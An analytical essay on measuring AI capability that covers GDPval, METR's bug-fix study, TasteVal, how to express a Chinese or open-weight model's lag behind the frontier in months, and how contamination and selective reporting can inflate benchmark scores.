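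OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed Harvey's tasks at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That may overstate the difference in skill, because a submission passes only if it meets every requirement. If a hypothetical task has 20 requirements and misses are independent, a model that meets each requirement 95% of the time passes 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 36% of the time, while a model that meets each one 98% of the time passes 67% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring turns a three-point gap into a near doubling. But a client who can't use a memo with one serious error would care more about the doubling.

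### Blind comparison by professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, compares models' work with that of human professionals. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and require work products such as spreadsheets, presentations and reports. An average task takes an experienced professional about seven hours. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field reads the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human expert, and the result counts as a win, tie or loss for the model.

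At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came first on a set of 220 tasks, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5 came a close second. Claude did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculation, so Claude's lead may have come partly from how its work looked. By early 2026 the best model won or tied roughly 74% of comparisons, above the 50% that would mean parity with the professionals on this measure.

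The latest scores come from two successors that can't be read on the same scale. OpenAI now uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on it, which gives the size of the step but not the level reached. Artificial Analysis runs the GDPval tasks with its own tools and compares the models' work blind, in pairs. It publishes Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In late November 2026 the top of its table was:

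| Model | Developer | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1838 | ±23 |

A ten-point difference means winning 51% of the time, so three developers, one of them Chinese, are practically tied on this rating. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the same company's overall index, is sixth, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15. A rating like this one compares models only with each other, so it would look the same whether they were all very bad or all very good. The original GDPval compared them with human professionals.

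Professionals' verdicts are too slow and expensive to reward every answer in a training run. Developers can instead collect a few thousand verdicts and train a reward model on them, or study the comparisons the model lost and turn the experts' complaints into rubric items. They can also save the comparisons for testing the trained model and train on something cheaper. Even as a test, the comparisons are limited because graders judge a finished product that they didn't ask for and don't have to use.

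In METR's study of bug fixes, project maintainers and automatic tests judged the same work. The study covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 tasks from three open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 68% of the original human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted therefore scores 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

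The maintainers turned down some fixes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other fixes passed every test but broke something else or did not solve the reported problem. For 27 problems, the maintainers also looked at fixes that had failed the tests, and they found only one that was valid.

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, a negligible difference, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Anyone comparing the two companies only by test results would have missed Anthropic's lead.

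METR suspected that better instructions would fix many of the faults in the models' code, and did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Later results partly support this. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, built FrontierCode, a private benchmark that grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. For that test, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for clean code. The model scored 53.3% on the main set of version 1.1, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. Some of what looks like taste in programming is a list of unwritten preferences, which become much easier to check, and apparently to match, once someone writes them down.

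### Results in real use

The last substitute is to let people use the work and record what happens. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the makers of the code editor Cursor did this to train a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In one reward scheme it describes, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while making no suggestion earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Making a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

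This works because a programmer responds within seconds and makes hundreds of such choices a day. It still measures acceptance rather than correctness, since a bug may surface months later. In most professional work, delay is the main difficulty. A contract dispute may take years to resolve, and even then nobody can tell how much the AI's draft contributed or rerun the dispute with a different draft. Developers therefore have fewer chances to train a model on the results that best reflect the quality of its work.

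Machine learning research is an exception, because a developer can produce the outcomes on demand by running the experiments. It is therefore a good field for studying whether judgement follows from skills that are easier to check.

### Does practice on checkable tasks improve the rest?

If training on maths and code also made models better at legal strategy or at choosing research problems, the lack of a verifier would matter much less. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that this is happening and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already argued in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) that models would probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 and still fail at routine real-world work through at least 2029.

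Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that models struggle to learn mental functions that shape people's behavior but are hard to infer from it, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge and switching approach when a problem changes. Text and test scores carry little trace of these functions, so models have little to learn them from. The gap is also hard to see because benchmarks concentrate on what AI has already mastered.

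Others, however, hold that judgement can be measured and trained like any other skill once someone collects the right verdicts. Anthropic advertised its Opus 4.7 model as more "tasteful", and told Axios for *AI's taste test* (2026) that the word meant closer agreement with what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. A company can measure that agreement by asking practitioners, or sometimes by using past decisions. Management researchers fine-tuned language models on years of journals' publication decisions, then had them sort research pitches into four tiers of quality. Eleven frontier models averaged 31% on the task, little better than guessing, and panels of editors reached 42% by majority vote. Every fine-tuned model scored higher than both. However, the fine-tuned models learned which papers journals publish, which isn't quite the same as learning which ideas are good.

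That result comes from training on the judgement itself, so it does not show that practice on checkable tasks would have taught it, and the 31% suggests that such practice had not. It is also unclear whether judgement learned in one field carries over to another. One of the researchers behind TASTE, the test of research proposals, doubts that training on one such benchmark would help much on others, and remarks that models would be much stronger by now if such transfer were easy. Baig and colleagues were answering the worry that their test would speed up AI research in general. TASTE is also imprecise. Anthropic describes it as 92 pairs of proposals, which gives the best model's score of 60% a margin of error of about ten points either way, so that model might be doing no better than chance.

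TasteVal, which tests skill at choosing experiments, is the best evidence on the other side. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the programming for every model and every human, so that no participant could make up for poor judgement with good programming. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

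Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs by measuring how soon the stronger one reached the weaker one's final score. If the expert needed all 40 hours of computing to reach that score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, while GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 0.03. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

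People who believe that skills transfer can point out that AI companies may not yet have trained models directly to choose experiments, in which case models have improved at it through general progress, much of it from training on maths and code. If companies have trained for it, the skill is evidently trainable. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on TasteVal, but he adds that the score may partly reflect leaked tasks and that the writer Gwern sees serious problems in the test.

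Sceptics can object that these results all come from tasks a program can check. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program can score in under ten minutes, with little noise. When they hid the score on four of the tasks and told the model only that a hidden measure existed, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Roughly half of the measured skill seems to depend on having a clear number to aim at, although with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had seen the score.

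If the chasm were "growing", the newer model in that small experiment should have kept much less of its ability than the older one once the score was hidden. It kept more, 49% compared with 40%. METR's bug-fix data are just as inconclusive. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that had set records. There is fair evidence of a gap between checkable and open-ended work, but almost none in these two studies that it is widening.

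The methods that models tried in TasteVal give the sceptics a better argument. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final entries by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The strongest entries combined or adapted known methods. But none of the human experts' entries contained a new component either, so the test can't distinguish an inventive researcher from a competent one within 40 hours on one chip. The experts were better than the models at judging when to believe a result. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

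The three-month doubling describes only how quickly a model reaches a given score. The quality of the model's final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal does not test how well AI agents choose research problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer, by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields went on to do. The agents fell well short. Making the population of agents up to 17 times larger did not close the gap, and giving them more background on the field made their ideas more varied but not much closer to the human ones. The agents were better at identifying the directions a field was taking than at turning a direction into a concrete approach. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than newer models did, even though the newer ones may have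 seen the published work. This is evidence against the expectation that judgement improves along with other capabilities. However, agreement with other researchers is a questionable measure of research taste, since the best idea in a field may be one that nobody else had.

Training on tasks that a program can check seems to help with open-ended work to the extent that the work can be broken into steps with visible results. It seems to help much less with deciding what is worth doing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads the test of choosing experiments, but its critics complain that it struggles to work out what they asked for.

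### Who holds the material

Any serious AI developer can afford to measure skills that a program cannot check. Human professionals would need about 9,200 hours to do all 1,320 GDPval tasks once, at seven hours each. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, that would cost about $1.1 million, excluding the cost of writing and grading the tasks. Training is harder to afford, because a useful set of tasks may have to be a hundred times larger and needs renewing as models improve.

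Followers can hire graders from the same professions as the leader does, but they can't easily get records of professionals using a model on their own work, correcting its output and deciding whether to keep the result. A company with many paying customers in law or finance collects such records through normal business and can use them as far as its contracts allow. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. A developer can more easily learn what a good template looks like if its customers send in theirs.

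Customers own some of the best measures, such as Harvey's legal tasks and Cognition's FrontierCode. Jane Street, a trading firm, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own coding benchmarks and on what it calls trading intuition, and OpenAI published the firm's verdict in its announcement. A firm like this has good reason to try each new model, whoever made it, and to tell the developer where it fell short. Followers as well as leaders can get this feedback, provided their models are good enough for the firm to try.

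## How to turn test scores into a lead in months

### Why a gap in points is not a length of time

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported the scores behind that figure. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of 83.4.

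To turn 2.3 points into months, one would need the date when an American model first scored 81.1. That date would be about five weeks back if the top score had been rising by 2 points a month, but more than a year back if it had been rising by 2 points a year.

The narrowing from 15% to 3% is also weaker evidence of catching up than it looks, because scores can't go above 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower always stays exactly six months behind, and that every six months a model's odds of solving a task multiply by 3.3. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% success rate means odds of 3.)

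| Leader's score | Score of a follower six months behind | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 27 |
| 95% | 85% | 10 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

The gap falls from 27 points to 2 even though the follower is still just as far behind in time. The leading models on LiveBench score well below 99%, so this effect probably explains only part of the narrowing that Bloomberg Intelligence found.

### Starting and stopping a clock

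The most direct way to measure a lead in time is to count the days between the leader reaching a score and a follower reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives this interval, 4.3 months, as R1's lag.

That answer depends on the tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) compared open and closed models on a different set of tasks and found that neither R1 nor any other open model had really caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models 11 months after o1-preview came out. The same OpenAI advance therefore gave the company a lead of 4.3 months on one measure and more than 11 months on another.

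Developers also release models at irregular intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) therefore compares the follower with both. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Those models were then 5.3 and 4.4 months old, so Kimi K3's lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines gives a lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but they would hide a sudden jump by the follower.

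A follower's lag also grows each day until its next release, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Raschka put it 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and the model hadn't changed. If a follower releases a model every four months and is two months behind on each release day, its lag climbs from two months to six before the next release and averages four.

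### Fitting one ability score across many tests

A clock needs a score that means the same thing for every model, which is hard to get when testers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way around this. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, model *i* solves task *j* with probability

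*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function that turns a difference between two reward-model scores into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above, 88%. Rearranging gives the odds of success:

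*p*<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>ij</sub>) = *e*<sup>*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub></sup>

If models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, so A's odds of success are *e*<sup>*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub></sup> times B's, whatever the task. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took some of both models' tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark gets a difficulty *D*, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *α*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score for a model with ability *θ* is σ(*α*(*θ* − *D*)). The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that only differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, 5 points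 corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success.

An ability score still has to be converted into months to give a lag. Using one score also assumes that a single number can describe a model. If followers catch up faster on skills that are easy to check, the fitted ability blends their fast and slow progress, and the lag depends on how many tests of each kind went into the index. An overall lag therefore can't show whether leads fade faster on measurable skills.

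### Looking back and looking forward

People use "behind" for two quantities. The usual one is the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. The other is the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the present frontier. Only the backward-looking lag can be observed at the time someone states it. For example, DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Those 130 days were a forward-looking lag when o1-preview came out, and nobody could know the figure until R1 was released, when it became a backward-looking lag.

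When the pace of progress changes, the time since the leader had the follower's score differs from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score. On the scale that Raschka uses, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 323 in June 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 about 337 at the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on 3 December. If those levels are close to the models' exact scores, the frontier rose about 14 points in the first 12 weeks and about 31 in the next 13. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, was at the level the frontier had reached three months earlier. At the frontier's June-to-September pace, it would need about six months to gain the missing 31 points. Zvi made a similar point in July in *On Kimi K3*, where he estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six. That was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

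Some forecasts of the forward-looking lag have been too high and others too low. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* extrapolated a trend and concluded that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December. Raschka's figure for the lag on that date is 93 days. *Prediction* also found that the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months, which was a good reason to doubt its forecast.

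In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model, only to selected organisations. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match its score on the ECI about 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out seven months after Mythos Preview and scored above Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost as highly as Mythos Preview. Chinese models may therefore have caught up earlier than forecast, though Kimi's score comes from a different index.

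A figure in a headline may also be a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a projected gap of up to nine months if controls on chips and copying tighten. The measured gap is three to six months.

### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. In the company's own tests, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model and placed it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5.

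CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, using DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 and the same agent software and token budgets for every model:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
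| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
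| All five | Fitted ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The last row comes from item response theory. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are 3<sup>460/200</sup> = 3<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on a task that V4 solves 10% of the time. Each ability score has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the odds ratio is between about 10 and 16.

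That ratio is still not a lag, since GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4. To get a lag, CAISI plotted the fitted abilities of 35 models against their release dates, drew a trend line for each country's frontier and measured the distance between the lines in months.

The factor of 12.5 looks too large compared with the benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 81/19 ≈ 4.3 and V4's are 74/26 ≈ 2.8, a ratio of only 1.5. Even on PortBench the ratio is about 4.5. This is partly because the 12.5 applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose GPT-5.5 has odds of 100 on each task in the easy half of a benchmark and odds of 1 on each task in the hard half. It would score about 75% overall. V4, with odds 12.5 times lower on every task, would score 48%, so the ratio of their overall odds would be only about 3. The rest of the discrepancy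 may arise because the statistical model fits badly. V4 ties with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but trails by 39 points in cybersecurity, so no single measure of ability can describe it well.

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but V4 is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first and 34 behind on the second. In each PortBench task, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so DeepSeek can't have trained on them. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, shows almost the same drop as V4 between the two tests, from 73% to 41%, so V4's drop isn't enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained it to do well on SWE-bench. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones.

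CAISI's own table also supports DeepSeek's claim on most of the tests. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine and came within five points on two more, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each. If those weights apply to the nine tests in the table, the three on which V4 did badly make up half the total. The disagreement between two months and eight is therefore mostly about which tests to count, rather than how well V4 did on any one of them.

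Because PortBench is undisclosed, nobody outside CAISI can check it for faulty tasks, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. CAISI could also choose tests after seeing which ones made a Chinese model look weak, or run the model badly. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running V4 correctly. That check is less reassuring for PortBench and the cybersecurity test, where a model works through agent software over many steps, than for a question-and-answer test.

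The best answer to the worry about PortBench is that V4 also fell far behind on ARC-AGI-2, whose semi-private tasks come from a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. Secrecy also keeps PortBench's tasks out of training data. CAISI has promised a detailed description, and it could meet more of the objection by letting an outside auditor inspect PortBench or by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them.

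Eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for that mix of fields. But for someone who wanted V4 for competition mathematics, it was level with models much newer than GPT-5.

### Current estimates and why they differ

Estimates of the overall lag since late 2025 range from just over one month to eight months. Several in the table use another organisation's scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, applies the clock method to Artificial Analysis' scores. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

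| Date | Source | Follower | Index | How the lag was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | Average since 2023; a statistical tie counts as catching up | About 3 months (3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI | Daily average since 2023; a score within 1 point counts as equal | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
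| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI | Daily average, January to May 2026; a statistical tie counts | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own scale | Distance between trend lines | 8 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | First closed model at the same score | 2.2 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | Nearest models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
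| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | METR time horizons | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 | First closed model at the same score | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
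| Late November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Scores only: 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points, no lag in months |

The choice of tests makes the biggest difference. The same writer produced the two results for Kimi K3 in the same week with the same method, yet one is more than three times the other. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. The preliminary ECI score drew on other tests, including FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag likewise rises from 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's tests to 8 months on CAISI's.

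Estimates also depend on the definition of catching up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lead rose from four months to six.

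Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier, with a score of 153.5. But the interval also includes the scores of closed models released much later than Gemini 3 Pro, so a lenient rule can shorten the lag considerably. The 5% rule is useful for ruling out a claim that a follower has caught up. As a central estimate, it understates the lag, because it treats a model that is probably weaker as an equal.

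Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months for Chinese models and three for open-weight models, partly because the two groups contained different models in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until September of that year, which lowers the open-weight average. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, which raises the Chinese average. Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so recent estimates for the two groups describe nearly the same models.

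All these estimates also count from the date a model is released publicly, so they leave out any time the leader had the model before then.

### What a saturated test hides

A test stops measuring a lead once the leader has solved nearly everything in it. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on OTIS-AIME-2025, and the ability estimate that best fits a perfect score is infinite. That test alone can set a minimum for GPT-5.5's ability, but it can't show how far above that minimum the model is. If a follower also reaches 100% three months later, the measured lead is three months, even if the leader has meanwhile learned to solve much harder problems. The most easily checked skills tend to have the most heavily used tests, which saturate early. Lags on those skills can therefore look short even if followers aren't learning faster.

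Testers respond by bringing in harder tasks, which restores the gap but breaks the comparison with earlier scores. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index as version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, although no model had got worse. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in late April, put the best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. Mozilla's September report put the difference at three points, and by late November it was 18.

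Between the two comparisons, Anthropic released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis changed its tests, so this does not show that the lead grew sixfold in under three months. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 15% of the total now depends on how many factual questions a model gets right and how often it invents an answer. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did somewhat worse on new tests of this kind. To turn the 18 points into months, someone would have to run older closed models on version 5.0.1 and find the earliest one that scored 47.

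Because tests change over time, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) chooses benchmarks suited to each era and sets the best result of that era to 100. On that scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 across four early tests and Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9. This works well for comparing models of the same generation, but a 36-point gap in 2023 may not represent the same difference in ability, or the same number of months, as a 36-point gap in 2026.

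The Progress Index that Raschka used is meant to solve this problem. Artificial Analysis fits it with item response theory so that models released years apart share one scale. The tests can change without changing the scale, provided that enough models take both old and new ones. But the index still relies on the assumption of a single ability, and it can separate the top models only if some of its tests are hard enough for them to fail.

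### Stating a lag responsibly

Anyone who quotes a lead in months can avoid most of these problems by working through six steps.

1. Name the leader, the follower and the date. "Chinese models" and "open-weight models" can give different answers, and any lag grows until the follower's next release.
2. Name the index and its version, and list the skills it covers. Compare scores only within one version or on a scale built to link versions.
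3. Look for headroom. If the leader scores above about 90%, find a harder test before treating a small gap as a short lag.
4. Give the backward-looking lag first, and label any forward-looking figure as a forecast.
5. State what counts as catching up, and give the dates of the leader's models just above and just below the follower's score.
6. Repeat the estimate on a held-out test or a different mix of skills. If the answers disagree, report the range.

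For example, on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1 that a released closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights. Estimates for earlier Chinese models ranged from just over one month to eight months, depending on the tests, so a buyer with unusual tasks should allow for a lag longer than 93 days.

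## How to tell whether public scores flatter a follower

V4 Pro looked two months behind on DeepSeek's own tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. When a lag depends this much on who chose the tests, the follower's scores may overstate its skill. The leader's scores may also be too high, so the lag is distorted by the difference between the two errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose the top score rises by 2 points a month, the follower's score is 6 points too high, and the leader's scores are all 2 points too high. The 4-point difference makes the follower look two months closer than it is.

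### How a score can rise without the skill

The crudest way public scores can flatter a follower is through contamination, which means that test tasks, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers collect text from across the web, where people post benchmark questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a test in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam, 57% of the time. Outsiders can run this kind of test without seeing the training data. It is most convincing when the hidden text is a wrong option, since knowing the subject doesn't help a model guess the wording.

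A contaminated model should also do much worse on new questions of the same difficulty, so testers can compare its scores on questions written before and after its training. Outsiders can't measure the full extent of the contamination, because the leading closed developers keep their training data secret, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data either.

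Scores can be inflated even after a developer deletes exact copies of the test from its training data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) cites studies in which training on rephrased or translated test questions also inflated scores. A developer can also raise its score by training on thousands of new tasks with the same format and scoring rules as the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, call this training on the test task, as opposed to training on the test set. Training on the test task is hard to detect, and benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

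Training on tasks like those in a public test isn't necessarily cheating, since a model that has practised on thousands of bug fixes has probably learned something about fixing bugs. Its score misleads only to the extent that the skill doesn't carry over to the same kind of work in another form. A natural way to check is to give the model and a comparison model a second test of the same skill in a different format. V4 Pro scored much lower on the private PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but so did a small OpenAI model, so the drop alone was weak evidence that V4 Pro's public score was misleading.

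A developer can also make a model look better without changing it, by choosing which results to publish. If two equally good models take 20 tests and chance decides each one, each model will win about ten. A developer that publishes only its wins will look unbeaten. Signs of this include tests that appeared in a developer's last announcement but not in its new one, and settings that change from one test to the next. The best check is a list of tests that an outsider chose before seeing any results.

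On a leaderboard, a developer may be able to submit many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Suppose that *N* versions are equally good and that chance gives each rating a standard error of *s* points. On average, the highest rating will be too high by *s* × *m*<sub>N</sub>, where *m*<sub>N</sub> is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated of ten versions will look about 15 points better than it is. Votes collected after the release will reveal this inflation, because they played no part in choosing which version to publish.

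### Llama 4 and the dispute over LM Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. An experimental version ranked second on the voting site LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena, now Arena), behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd. That version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

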